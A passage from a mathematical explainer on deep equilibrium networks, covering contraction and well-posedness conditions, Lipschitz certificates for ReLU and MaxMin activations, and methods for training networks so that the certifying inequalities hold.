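Since 1 + α² is at least 2α, the determinant is at most −12α, which is negative. Therefore, no Λ and Π satisfy the contraction LMI. With Λ = I, the inequality fails for all frequencies between about 0.27 and 3.73. It holds at ω = 0 and at high frequencies, so checking only ω = 0 does not detect the failure.

For W = [0 s; −s 0], the determinant at ω = 1 is 4α − ½s²(1 + α²). It can be positive only if |s| < 2, and Λ = I then satisfies the inequality at every frequency. So the contraction LMI has a solution exactly when |s| < 2, but the well-posedness inequality holds for every s.

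### Why no constant metric works

The LMI is only a sufficient condition, so the lack of a solution doesn't prove that the network fails to contract. In *RNNs of RNNs*, a study of networks of interacting brain areas, Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021) gave a direct argument that the network fails to contract for weights of ±2 and above. They treat the claim that diagonal stability implies contraction as a conjecture. Gokhale and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument for weights of ±4.

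The argument compares two situations. Let Π = [a m; m b] be any candidate metric for the ReLU network with weights ±4. If only unit 1 is active in two nearby trajectories, their distance shrinks for every Δv only if

ab > m² + 4b², and therefore a > 4b.

If only unit 2 is active, the same calculation gives b > 4a. No positive a and b satisfy both conditions. (Gokhale and colleagues work with the equation for z and have two wrong signs in one matrix, but its determinant is correct.)

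The conflict arises because an inactive unit sends no signal. When only unit 1 is active, the network is a chain from unit 1 to unit 2. A difference in unit 1 then creates a difference in unit 2, and the total can fall only if the metric gives unit 1 much more weight. When only unit 2 is active, the chain runs the other way. Each chain is stable by itself, but the second needs a metric that gives unit 2 much more weight instead.

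For general s, let d₁ and d₂ be the slopes of the two activations between the trajectories. The squared Euclidean distance changes at the rate

−2‖Δv‖² + 2s(d₂ − d₁)Δv₁Δv₂.

If the slopes are equal, the feedback has no effect on the distance, because its contributions through the two units cancel. If the slopes differ, the contributions may not cancel, but the last term is at most |s|‖Δv‖², so the network contracts at rate 1 − |s|/2 if |s| < 2. For |s| ≥ 2, the conditions on a and b contradict each other. In this family, then, the LMI certifies every ReLU network that contracts in a constant metric.

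The argument also holds for activations whose slope is never zero, such as tanh. Kozachkov and colleagues show that with weights of ±4, no constant metric exists even if the slopes only range from ½ to 1.

Antisymmetric feedback doesn't break contraction when it bypasses the activations. Kozachkov and colleagues connect contracting subnetworks by linear feedback of any strength, and the whole network still contracts. If the subnetworks contract in Euclidean distance, the connection matrix from one to another only has to be the negative transpose of the matrix in the reverse direction. These connections carry v instead of φ(v), so an inactive unit can't switch off one direction of the loop.

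### Changing inputs can drive trajectories apart

These arguments only rule out weighted Euclidean norms. For weights of ±4, a short calculation rules out every other fixed norm as well. Suppose unit 1 alone is active for 0.75 time units, then unit 2 alone for the same time, and so on. In the first phase, the difference between two nearby trajectories changes from (Δv₁, Δv₂) to

e^(−0.75) (Δv₁, Δv₂ − 3Δv₁),

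and in the second phase to e^(−0.75) (Δv₁ + 3Δv₂, Δv₂), with the new values of Δv₁ and Δv₂. A full cycle multiplies the difference by

e^(−1.5) [−8 3; −3 1].

This matrix has an eigenvalue of about −1.53, so some differences grow by 53% in every cycle. If all differences shrank in some fixed norm during both phases, they would also shrink in that norm over the full cycle, so no such norm exists.

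If the input reaches both units, for example with U = I, a time-varying input can produce this switching. Two trajectories that start close together and receive the same input then move apart. This network is therefore a counterexample to the statement by Revay and colleagues that contraction extends directly to time-varying inputs.

Kozachkov and colleagues left open whether diagonal stability implies contraction in a metric that changes with the state. The calculation shows that it does not when inputs change, at least for metrics that stay between fixed upper and lower bounds, because no such metric can make separating trajectories approach each other. They did prove contraction under the extra assumption that the slopes of the activations rise slowly enough, but the switching input violates this assumption.

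### What still holds

The DEQ itself remains well-posed, because the proof with monotone operators never uses the differential equation. The Lipschitz theorem needs only well-posedness and the activation constraint, so it also stands. With U = W_o = I and Λ = I, the Lipschitz inequality for W = [0 4; −4 0] becomes

2I − (2/γ)I ≻ 0,

which holds for every γ > 1. The limit γ = 1 is the exact Lipschitz constant for ReLU: when only unit 1 is active, z₁ = x₁ + b₁, so the output changes exactly as much as x₁. When both units are active, the feedback reduces the sensitivity to 1/√17 ≈ 0.24. A network can therefore have a small, exact Lipschitz certificate although its differential equation does not contract.

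With a constant input, the differential equation still converges to the solution from every starting point. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, trace versions of this result back through several decades of work on neural networks. Here is one proof. Let v* be the rest point, z* = φ(v*), Δv = v − v* and Δz = z − z*, and define

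V = Σ λ_i ∫ (φ(a) − z*_i) da, with a running from v*_i to v_i.

V is never negative, because φ is nondecreasing. Its rate of change is ΔzᵀΛv̇, and v̇ = −Δv + WΔz. By the activation constraint, this rate is at most

−½Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz.

So V falls as long as z differs from z*. Since V is never negative, the integral of ‖Δz‖² over all time is finite. The equation v̇ = −Δv + WΔz then implies that Δv converges to zero.

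This proof needs only Λ, but it compares a trajectory with a point v* that does not move. If v* moved too, the derivative of V would contain extra terms that could be positive.

The proof also repairs the cutting-plane method of Revay and colleagues, which used Π to find a half-space containing the solution. The proof shows that (z* − z)ᵀΛv̇ > 0 at any trial point with z ≠ z*, so z* lies in a half-space that depends only on Λ.

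### Inequalities that keep the metric

To guarantee contraction for general weights, one has to keep Π as an unknown. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derive such inequalities for different activations and for both continuous and discrete time. In discrete time, the network follows the plain iteration v ← Wφ(v) + Ux + b. Contraction then means that each step multiplies all distances in the metric Π by at most some κ < 1. In continuous time, c > 0 is the contraction rate. For each case, the unknowns are Π ≻ 0 and a positive diagonal Λ:

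| | Slopes in [−1, 1] | Slopes in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | [Λ − κ²Π, 0; 0, WᵀΠW − Λ] ⪯ 0 | [−κ²Π, Λ; Λ, WᵀΠW − 2Λ] ⪯ 0 |
| Differential equation | [Λ − 2(1 − c)Π, ΠW; WᵀΠ, −Λ] ⪯ 0 | [−2(1 − c)Π, ΠW + Λ; WᵀΠ + Λ, −2Λ] ⪯ 0 |

The bottom right entry is the contraction LMI from the previous section. Four more inequalities cover the equation for z.

Gokhale and colleagues prove that every W that satisfies the condition for slopes in [−1, 1] also satisfies it for slopes in [0, 1], because the quadratic forms of the two matrices differ by −(Δv − Δz)ᵀΛ(Δv − Δz), which is never positive. They also prove that every W that satisfies the discrete-time condition with factor κ satisfies the continuous-time condition with rate c = (1 − κ²)/2, because the difference there is −‖Δv − WΔz‖²_Π. The differential equation with slopes in [0, 1] therefore allows the most weight matrices.

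For slopes in [−1, 1], moving to continuous time does not certify any additional weight matrices. Each of the two inequalities is feasible if and only if some positive diagonal Λ satisfies Λ − WᵀΛW ≻ 0, which is the small-gain condition from the previous section.

Changing the norm also avoids LMIs. Davydov and colleagues measure distance with the weighted ℓ₁ norm, a weighted sum of absolute values. Their test replaces the off-diagonal entries of W with their absolute values and requires every eigenvalue of the result to have a real part below 1. This takes much less computation than an LMI, but it discards the signs of the connections between units. They show that every matrix that passes this kind of test is diagonally stable, but not every diagonally stable matrix passes.

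Three small examples show how far the tests differ:

| Test | One unit, weight w | [0 s; −s 0] | [k −k; k −k] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration, slopes in [−1, 1] | −1 < w < 1 | −1 < s < 1 | −0.5 < k < 0.5 |
| Iteration, slopes in [0, 1] | −1 < w < 1 | −1 < s < 1 | −1 < k < 1 |
| Differential equation, slopes in [−1, 1] | −1 < w < 1 | −1 < s < 1 | −0.5 < k < 0.5 |
| Differential equation, slopes in [0, 1] | w < 1 | −2 < s < 2 | −1 < k < 1 |
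| Weighted ℓ₁ norm | w < 1 | −1 < s < 1 | −0.71 < k < 0.71 |
| Well-posedness inequality | w < 1 | every s | −1 < k < 1 |

For a symmetric weight matrix W whose largest eigenvalue α lies between 0 and 1, the LMI for the differential equation with slopes in [0, 1] certifies the optimal rate 1 − α from the previous section. The version for z needs no solver, because Gokhale and colleagues satisfy the LMI with Λ = 4αI and the matrix Π that solves W = Π^(1/2) − Π/(4α).

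For general weights, they call the LMIs sharp, meaning they are the tightest conditions one can obtain by combining these quadratic constraints with the S-procedure.

### Constructing contracting weights directly

During training, W changes at every step, and solving an LMI each time would be slow. Gokhale and colleagues instead give a formula that produces exactly the matrices that pass the LMI. They start from the version for z with slopes in [0, 1], whose Schur complement is

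(Π + WᵀΛ)Λ⁻¹(Π + ΛW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)Π.

This holds exactly when Λ^(−1/2)(Π + ΛW) = 2√(1 − c) RΠ^(1/2) for some matrix R with ‖R‖ ≤ 1. Solving for W gives

W = 2√(1 − c) Λ^(−1/2)RΠ^(1/2) − Λ⁻¹Π.

For one unit, let t = √(Π/Λ). The formula becomes w = 2√(1 − c)Rt − t² with −1 ≤ R ≤ 1 and t > 0. The largest weight it produces is 1 − c, at R = 1 and t = √(1 − c), and it also produces every smaller weight.

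Training can then use ordinary gradient descent on two unrestricted n × n matrices X and Y and a vector d, with

R = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2), Π = YᵀY + εI and Λ = diag(e^(−2d)),

where ε is a small positive constant. Every choice of X, Y and d gives a contracting network. The price is 2n² + n trainable numbers for a matrix with n² entries.

In their image classifiers, Gokhale and colleagues go a step further and let ordinary feed-forward networks compute X, Y, d and the input term from each image. Every image then gets its own W, and each of these matrices passes the LMI. They compare the result with the networks of Revay and colleagues and with the monotone operator networks of Winston and Kolter:

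| Data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Revay and colleagues | not listed | 98.2% |
| MNIST | Winston and Kolter | 84,000 | 99.1% |
| MNIST | Gokhale and colleagues | 89,000 | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Revay and colleagues | not listed | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Winston and Kolter | 172,000 | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 78.27% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | Winston and Kolter | 854,000 | 82.0% |
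| CIFAR-10, augmented | Gokhale and colleagues | 134,000 | 82.30% |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. "Augmented" means that the training data also included altered copies of the images. The clearest gain is in the last two rows, where the new network matches a network more than six times its size.

The advantage over Revay and colleagues' networks likely comes from letting W depend on the image, but the comparison doesn't test this separately. A larger choice of fixed weight matrices can't explain the advantage, because every W that passes the contraction LMI also satisfies the well-posedness inequality, so their networks could already use it.

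That flexibility also costs the global Lipschitz bound. If W and the input term B = Ux + b both vary with x, two inputs no longer share the same weights, and the Lipschitz inequality doesn't apply. What Gokhale and colleagues prove instead is a local bound,

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ (‖Λ‖/δ)(ℓ_W‖z(x′)‖ + ℓ_B)‖x − x′‖.

Here ℓ_W and ℓ_B are Lipschitz constants of W and B as functions of x, and δ > 0 is a margin in the well-posedness inequality. The bound grows with the size of z(x′), so no single γ is valid for all inputs.

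### Splitting or simulation

The contraction LMI excludes some networks that Peaceman–Rachford splitting can still solve using a matrix inverse, such as the one with weights ±4. For a contracting network, one can simulate the differential equation instead. Each step needs only a multiplication by W, and the distance to the solution falls at a known rate.

Forward-backward splitting also avoids the inverse and covers the wider class, but it may need a very small step size. For the network with weights ±4, the step size must stay below 2/17. With the best step size, the standard bounds guarantee an error 1,000 times smaller after about 228 iterations, while Peaceman–Rachford splitting needs about 28.

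Graph neural networks, where the inverse costs most, have a copy of the same hidden units at every node of a graph. In the version that Gokhale and colleagues study, the hidden values form a matrix Z with one column per node, and

Ż = −Z + φ(WZA + UX).

X contains the inputs, and A describes the connections between nodes. With 16 units at each of 10,000 nodes, Peaceman–Rachford splitting would have to invert a matrix with 160,000 rows, one for each hidden value. The matrix in the contraction test for W has only 32 rows, however large the graph is. The whole network contracts at rate c if W passes this test, A is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and ΠΛ⁻¹Π ⪯ 4(1 − c)Π. W doesn't have to be symmetric. The result extends to graphs whose matrix A becomes symmetric after rescaling the nodes, but Gokhale and colleagues leave general directed graphs as an open problem.

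## What changes when the activation sorts its inputs?

Some activations don't act on each unit separately. GroupSort divides the hidden units into groups of equal size and sorts the numbers within each group. In groups of two, this is MaxMin, which puts the larger number first:

MaxMin(v₁, v₂) = (max(v₁, v₂), min(v₁, v₂)).

MaxMin turns (2, 5) into (5, 2) and leaves (5, 2) as it is. It preserves the sum v₁ + v₂ and replaces the difference v₁ − v₂ with its absolute value.

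The Householder activation is a variant with a trainable direction, given by a unit vector a. It leaves v unchanged if aᵀv > 0 and otherwise reflects it to (I − 2aaᵀ)v. The two formulas agree on the boundary aᵀv = 0, so the activation is continuous. With a = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two entries of v, which gives MaxMin.

### Why Lipschitz networks use sorting

The simplest way to guarantee a Lipschitz bound of 1 is to stack layers whose own Lipschitz constants are at most 1. Each layer then either preserves the gradient's length or shortens it, and ReLU shortens it whenever a unit that matters for the output is inactive. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and nondecreasing 1-Lipschitz activations that act on each unit separately. It proves that any such network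 whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere is linear.

Such a network can't represent |x|. With MaxMin, two units are enough. The input weights (1, −1)/√2 turn x into (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 give |x|. Both weight vectors have norm 1. As long as the order within each group stays the same, GroupSort applies a fixed permutation, which preserves the length of the gradient. Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

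The length of the gradient affects how tight the certified radius is. With two classes, let F be the difference between their scores, and suppose F is 1-Lipschitz. Then |F(x)| is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary, so it is a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that wherever the gradient is shorter than 1, F grows more slowly than this distance, so the certified radius underestimates it.

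*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduced the Householder activation and compared it with MaxMin. In a 40-layer network for CIFAR-10, Householder raised accuracy from 71.63% to 73.24%. The share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 108/255 rose from 24.13% to 28.48%. With 20 layers, this certified share barely changed (31.08% and 30.99%).

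If every weight matrix in a feed-forward GroupSort network is orthogonal, the Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact and needs no semidefinite program. However, many engineers train MaxMin networks without this constraint because it makes training too difficult. In a DEQ, orthogonal weights don't guarantee that the equilibrium equation has a solution. With W = I, the equation is z = MaxMin(z + Ux + b). Since MaxMin preserves sums, the equation has no solution unless the entries of Ux + b add up to zero.

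### Why the earlier constraint fails

The Lipschitz proof for slope-restricted activations relied on (Δv − Δz)ᵀΛΔz ≥ 0 for every positive diagonal Λ. MaxMin violates this inequality for every such Λ. When the input goes from (0, 5) to (1, 5), the output goes from (5, 0) to (5, 1), so Δv = (1, 0) and Δz = (0, 1). The left-hand side is then −λ₂, which is negative because the second output changes while the second input does not.

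The existence proof with monotone operators fails too, because it needs the activation to be the proximal map of a convex function. Such a map has symmetric derivative matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. When MaxMin swaps its inputs, its derivative is [0 1; 1 0], which has the eigenvalue −1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that with groups of three, the derivative may not be symmetric, because sorting can move three numbers in a cycle.

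One could try to avoid the problem by writing MaxMin with ReLU units:

max(v₁, v₂) = v₂ + max(0, v₁ − v₂), min(v₁, v₂) = v₂ − max(0, v₂ − v₁).

MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, can be rewritten as a residual ReLU network. LipSDP applies to that network because ReLU is slope-restricted. However, *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* shows that the smallest bound LipSDP can certify this way for a single MaxMin activation is √2, although the activation's Lipschitz constant is 1.

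The slack comes from treating the two ReLU units as independent. Between any two inputs with different values of d = v₁ − v₂, their slopes s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, because max(0, d) − max(0, −d) = d. The quadratic constraints only require each slope to lie between 0 and 1, so they allow s₁ = s₂ = 1. An input change of (1, 0) would then produce an output change of (1, 1), which is √2 times as long.

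### A constraint built from lengths and sums

Pauli and colleagues instead start from two properties of sorting. Let Δv_g and Δz_g be the changes in the inputs and outputs of group g.

1. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so ‖Δz_g‖ ≤ ‖Δv_g‖. Sorting two vectors preserves their lengths, and it can't lower their inner product, because the inner product is largest when both vectors have the same order. The distance between the vectors therefore can't grow.

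2. Sorting preserves the sum of the group. If s_v and s_z are the sums of the entries of Δv_g and Δz_g, then s_v = s_z.

The first property gives the inequality λ_g(‖Δv_g‖² − ‖Δz_g‖²) ≥ 0 for any λ_g ≥ 0. The second gives three equations,

μ_g(s_v² − s_z²) = 0, 2ν_g(s_v s_z − s_z²) = 0 and 2τ_g(s_v s_z − s_v²) = 0,

in which the weights μ_g, ν_g and τ_g may have either sign. Let E be the square matrix with a 1 in every entry and one row per unit of the group, so that s_v² = Δv_gᵀEΔv_g. Adding everything up over all groups gives the incremental quadratic constraint

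[Δv; Δz]ᵀ [T − 2S, P + S; P + S, −T − 2P] [Δv; Δz] ≥ 0.

The matrices T, P and S are block diagonal. For group g, their blocks are

T_g = λ_gI + μ_gE, P_g = ν_gE and S_g = τ_gE.

For the Householder activation, the same constraint holds with I − aaᵀ in place of E, because the reflection changes only the component of v along a.

Setting T = I and P = S = 0 gives ‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δv‖², which recovers the correct Lipschitz constant of 1 for MaxMin. For groups of two, T has as many free parameters as there are hidden units, like Λ.

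One of the three blocks, S, can always be set to zero, because adding 2τ_g(s_v s_z − s_v²) has the same effect as raising ν_g by τ_g and lowering μ_g by 2τ_g. This explains why, in Pauli and colleagues' experiments on residual networks, setting either P or S to zero left the bound unchanged, but setting both to zero raised it. For a residual network with five layers of 32 units, the bound rose from 29.75 to 33.04. From here on, S = 0.

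P contributes the equation s_v = s_z, while T alone can express only the weaker s_v² = s_z². With μ_g = −c and ν_g = c, the two remaining equations combine into −c(s_v − s_z)² = 0. By Finsler's lemma, a standard result on quadratic forms, adding this term with a large enough c works as well as substituting s_v = s_z directly.

### The contraction inequality

For DEQs, Pauli and colleagues prove well-posedness with the differential equation

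ż = −z + φ(Wz + Ux + b),

whose rest points are the solutions of the DEQ. They show that the DEQ is well-posed if there are T, P and S of the form above and a matrix Π ≻ 0 with

[−2Π, Π; Π, 0] + [Wᵀ(T − 2S)W, Wᵀ(P + S); (P + S)W, −T − 2P] ≺ 0.

The proof is the same as for slope-restricted activations, except that it uses the new constraint. Multiplying the matrix inequality on both sides by (Δz, q), where q is the difference between the activation's outputs along two trajectories, shows that the trajectories contract in the metric Π.

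Pauli and colleagues say the KYP lemma can simplify the inequality, as it did for Revay and colleagues. They omit the derivation, calling it straightforward, but it is straightforward only if P and S are zero.

To apply the lemma, replace Δz with the oscillation p = gq, where g = 1/(1 + jω) as before. The terms with Π cancel, and for S = 0 the frequency-domain inequality is

T + 2P − gPW − g*WᵀP − |g|²WᵀTW ≻ 0 for every ω.

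### Without P, zero frequency decides

For P = 0 this becomes T − |g|²WᵀTW ≻ 0. At infinite frequency g is zero, so T has to be positive definite. WᵀTW is then positive semidefinite, and the inequality is hardest to satisfy where |g| is largest, at ω = 0. There it reads

WᵀTW ≺ T.

Together with T ≻ 0, this condition is equivalent to the contraction inequality with P = S = 0. In this case one can even do without the KYP lemma, because Π = T always works. Completing the square turns the quadratic form of the contraction inequality into

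−Δzᵀ(T − WᵀTW)Δz − (Δz − q)ᵀT(Δz − q),

which is negative unless Δz and q are both zero.

The condition T ≻ 0 has to be stated separately because WᵀTW ≺ T does not imply it. For example, take two units with W = E and T = I − E, where E is the all-ones matrix. Then WᵀTW − T = −I − E, which is negative definite, but T has an eigenvalue of −1.

With W = E, differences in the sum of the two units grow exponentially in the differential equation, so the system is not contracting. Without the condition T ≻ 0, the test would wrongly certify that it is.

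The inequality WᵀTW ≺ T resembles the small-gain condition from the section on the KYP lemma, but T need not be diagonal. The inequality means that W shrinks all distances in the norm ‖u‖_T = √(uᵀTu), and sorting never increases distances in this norm. The plain iteration z ← φ(Wz + Ux + b) therefore converges to the solution from every starting point. For slope-restricted activations, the well-posedness inequality did not guarantee this convergence.

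Feed-forward networks satisfy a chain of similar conditions. With P = S = 0 and l weight matrices, the Lipschitz program of Pauli and colleagues splits into

W₁ᵀT₁W₁ ⪯ ρI, W₂ᵀT₂W₂ ⪯ T₁, …, W_lᵀW_l ⪯ T_(l−1).

Each layer may have its own T. In a DEQ the hidden units feed back into themselves, so the same T appears on both sides. (The layer-by-layer method in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, by Pauli and colleagues, also covers GroupSort layers, but only in feed-forward networks.)

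The freedom to choose a non-diagonal T makes a difference even with two units. Let

W = [1 −1; 1 −1] and T = I − 0.4E = [0.6 −0.4; −0.4 0.6].

The norm of W is 2, so the test ‖W‖ < 1 fails. But T has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, and

WᵀTW = [0.4 −0.4; −0.4 0.4], so T − WᵀTW = 0.2I ≻ 0.

The network is well-posed. W turns a difference between the two units into a sum, MaxMin passes the sum on unchanged, and W then maps it to zero. This is why T gives the sum a small weight. For q = Ux + b, the solution is z = MaxMin(q) + |q₁ − q₂|(1, 1), and plain iteration from 0 reaches it in two steps.

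### With P, one frequency is not enough

Setting P = 0 excludes networks with strong negative feedback through the sum. For W = −1.5E, adding up the two equations gives

z₁ + z₂ = −3(z₁ + z₂) + q₁ + q₂,

which determines the sum. The difference is |q₁ − q₂|, because W adds the same number to both units. So the network is well-posed, but W has the eigenvalue −3, and no T ≻ 0 satisfies WᵀTW ≺ T unless all eigenvalues of W are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

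With T = I − ½E and P = E, the left-hand side of the frequency-domain inequality becomes

I + 1.5E + 6rE, where r = 1/(1 + ω²).

This is positive definite at every frequency, so a Π exists by the KYP lemma. In this example WᵀTW is zero, so the top left block of the contraction inequality is −2Π, which means Π must be positive definite.

In general, P brings back the problem that broke the simplification for slope-restricted activations. The terms gPW + g*WᵀP have an imaginary part unless PW is symmetric. If PW is symmetric, checking ω = 0 and ω = ∞ is enough, because the inequality at any other frequency is a weighted average of the two. Otherwise a network can pass at both ends and fail in between. Take

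W = [2 −4; 0 2], T = I − 2.4E and P = 2E.

At ω = 0 the left-hand side is 0.2I, and at ω = ∞ it is T + 2P = I + 1.6E. Both are positive definite. At ω = 1 it is

[1.4, 0.8 − 4j; 0.8 + 4j, 1.4],

whose determinant is negative. No other choice of multipliers can prove contraction, because the differential equation does not contract. While v₁ > v₂ in both trajectories, their difference follows Δż = (W − I)Δz, and both eigenvalues of W − I are 1.

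The DEQ itself is still well-posed. Solving for the sum and the difference gives

z₁ − z₂ = |q₁ + 3q₂| and z₁ + z₂ = 2|q₁ + 3q₂| + q₁ + q₂.

For example, when q = (1, 0), z = (2, 1). Then Wz + q = (1, 2), which MaxMin sorts back into (2, 1).

An inequality that holds at every frequency may not be enough, because the KYP lemma guarantees a symmetric Π but not a positive definite one. For W = E, T = I − E and P = ½E, all terms with W cancel, and the left-hand side is I at every frequency. But this is the network whose differential equation diverges, so no Π that satisfies the inequality is positive definite. Adding the condition T ⪰ 0 is sufficient, because the top left block of the contraction inequality then requires 2Π ≻ WᵀTW ⪰ 0.

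### A Lipschitz certificate for a network without a solution

The Lipschitz theorem of Pauli and colleagues needs no Π. It assumes that the DEQ is well-posed and states that √ρ is a Lipschitz bound if some T, P and S of the form above satisfy

[W_oᵀW_o, 0; 0, −ρI] + [W, U; I, 0]ᵀ [T − 2S, P + S; P + S, −T − 2P] [W, U; I, 0] ⪯ 0.

The quadratic form on the left is ‖Δy‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² plus the left-hand side of the activation constraint, so the proof for slope-restricted activations carries over.

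For the network with W = [1 −1; 1 −1] and U = W_o = I, the smallest ρ is 3 + 2√2. This gives the bound γ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which is exactly the Lipschitz constant.

For slope-restricted activations, the strict Lipschitz inequality also proved well-posedness. The inequality here does not, so the assumption is essential. Consider the MaxMin network with one input and

W = ½E, U = [1; 0], W_o = [1 −1] and no biases.

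Choose T = 2I, P = −E and S = 0. With Δv = WΔz + UΔx, the activation constraint then reduces to

2Δx² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0.

Since ‖Δy‖² = (Δz₁ − Δz₂)², the left-hand side of the Lipschitz inequality is the zero matrix when ρ = 2. This satisfies ⪯ 0, so the certified bound would be √2.

But when x ≠ 0, the network has no output to which the bound could apply. If m is the average of z₁ and z₂, the vector entering the activation is (m + x, m), whose entries sum to 2m + x. MaxMin preserves sums, so any solution must satisfy 2m = 2m + x, which is impossible unless x = 0. In that case, every z = (m, m) is a solution. Setting P to zero doesn't avoid the problem, because T = 2I − E satisfies the inequality with P = S = 0 and gives ρ = 1.

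### Strictness restores the solution

The counterexample works because the inequality is not strict. Consider its top left block, which multiplies Δz alone. If this block is negative definite, then adding back the positive semidefinite matrix W_oᵀW_o shows that

T + 2P − PW − WᵀP − WᵀTW ≻ 0.

This is the frequency-domain inequality at ω = 0, and it is sufficient for well-posedness:

1. Let q = Ux + b and F(z) = z − φ(Wz + q). The solutions of the DEQ are the points where F(z) = 0.

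2. Suppose F(z) = F(z′). Then the outputs of the activation differ by exactly Δz, and its inputs differ by Δv = WΔz. Putting this into the activation constraint gives

 Δzᵀ(T + 2P − PW − WᵀP − WᵀTW)Δz ≤ 0.

 By the strict inequality, Δz = 0. So F is injective, meaning that it never takes the same value twice.

3. Each ordering of the units within their groups gives a closed region bounded by flat faces, on which F is affine. There are finitely many regions, and F maps each of them to a closed set, so the set of all values of F is closed.

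4. The set of values is also open, because F is continuous and injective. This is Brouwer's theorem on invariance of domain. The only nonempty subset of n-dimensional space that is both open and closed is the whole space, so F takes the value 0.

The same proof covers the Householder activation, which is linear on two regions per group.

In the counterexample, the left-hand side of the zero-frequency inequality is [1 −1; −1 1]. It vanishes along (1, 1), and the solutions for x = 0 form a line in that direction. The matrix W = [2 −4; 0 2] satisfies the inequality with 0.2I, although its differential equation does not contract.

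The zero-frequency inequality thus plays the same role here as 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0 for slope-restricted activations. It also guarantees a finite Lipschitz bound, because one can scale up T and P until they outweigh W_oᵀW_o and then choose a large enough ρ. For 80 MaxMin units, the inequality has 120 unknowns, three for each of the 40 groups. As before, a user who minimises ρ has to check it separately.

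When the plain iteration diverges, one can still find z by splitting each group into its average and the deviations from it. Sorting leaves the average unchanged, so the averages satisfy linear equations. If the zero-frequency inequality holds, these equations have a unique solution for any given deviations, and substituting it leaves an equation for the deviations alone. The feedback remaining in that equation then shrinks the deviations in the norm weighted by the λ_g, so repeated sorting converges. For W = [2 −4; 0 2], the remaining feedback is zero, so the solution has an explicit formula.

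Pauli and colleagues tested their constraints on feed-forward and residual networks trained on handwritten digits, but they report no experiments with DEQs.

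## How can a network be trained so that the certificate always holds?

The semidefinite programs so far search for multipliers after the network has been trained. If training did not constrain the weights, the programs can return a very large γ, or no bound at all because W fails the well-posedness inequality. It is safer to keep the Lipschitz inequality true while gradient descent updates W, U and W_o.

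### Enforcing the inequality with a solver

The weight matrices that satisfy the well-posedness inequality do not form a convex set. Both [0 4; 0 0] and [0 0; 4 0] satisfy it, each with its own Λ, but their average, [0 2; 2 0], does not satisfy it for any Λ. The ReLU network with these averaged weights is not well-posed. Manchester and colleagues give a similar example with stable linear systems.

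Training is difficult because both factors in the product ΛW are now unknown. One remedy is to fix Λ in advance, but this allows only networks that the chosen Λ can certify. Another is to treat the products ΛW and ΛU as unknowns. Revay and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz inequality is equivalent to an LMI in Λ, ΛW, ΛU, W_o and γ. Multiplying ΛW and ΛU by Λ⁻¹ then recovers W and U.

A gradient step can still move the weights outside the allowed set. Projection moves them back to the nearest allowed point, which requires solving a semidefinite program after every step. For a network with 80 hidden units, 784 inputs and 10 outputs, projection involves 70,000 unknowns because every weight is unknown, compared with 81 for certifying the finished network. The computation a general solver needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns.

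*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* instead uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) with two copies of the weights. Ordinary training updates one copy, a semidefinite program makes the other satisfy the inequality, and a penalty keeps the two copies close. For a feed-forward network with 50 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits, this lowered the certified bound from 96.6 to 8.74 and hardly changed accuracy (96.65% and 96.45%). Training time rose from 56 to 2,566 seconds, a factor of about 45.

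The semidefinite program accounts for only part of the slowdown, though Revay and colleagues attribute the slowdown to it. On average, solving the program took 111 seconds per round, while the ordinary training between solves took 365 seconds.

A barrier term avoids the solver altogether. If M is the matrix that has to stay positive definite, one adds −c log det M to the training loss, with a small c > 0. This term grows without limit as M approaches the boundary of the allowed set. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, used such a barrier for feed-forward networks. There M has nonzero blocks only on and next to its diagonal, so the computation can go layer by layer. They measured these training times, relative to training without a constraint:

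| Method | Small two-dimensional task | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 1.15 to 1.30 | 1.74 |
| Projection | 7.35 | not listed |
| ADMM | 78.7 | 104.4 |

These figures qualify the claim by Revay and colleagues that barriers and projections are already a major bottleneck at around 100 units. A DEQ with cycles lacks the convenient block structure, but its barrier needs only one factorisation of an n × n matrix per step, which takes about as much computation as the matrix inverse that Peaceman–Rachford splitting already requires. But training with a barrier has to start from weights that satisfy the inequality, and every step has to be small enough not to jump over the boundary.

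Newer methods try to reduce the computation the solver needs. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) rewrites a feed-forward network so that the constraint is jointly convex in the transformed weights and multipliers. The computation needed for its semidefinite program still grows with the cube of the number of units, so the method also splits the program into one condition per layer and tests each condition on random low-dimensional subspaces. After the split, however, the best value for each layer is its squared spectral norm, which leads back to the crude product bound. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) builds the projection into the network as a differentiable layer. In tests on control problems, it satisfied the LMIs far more reliably than a penalty did.

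### Weights that cannot violate the inequality

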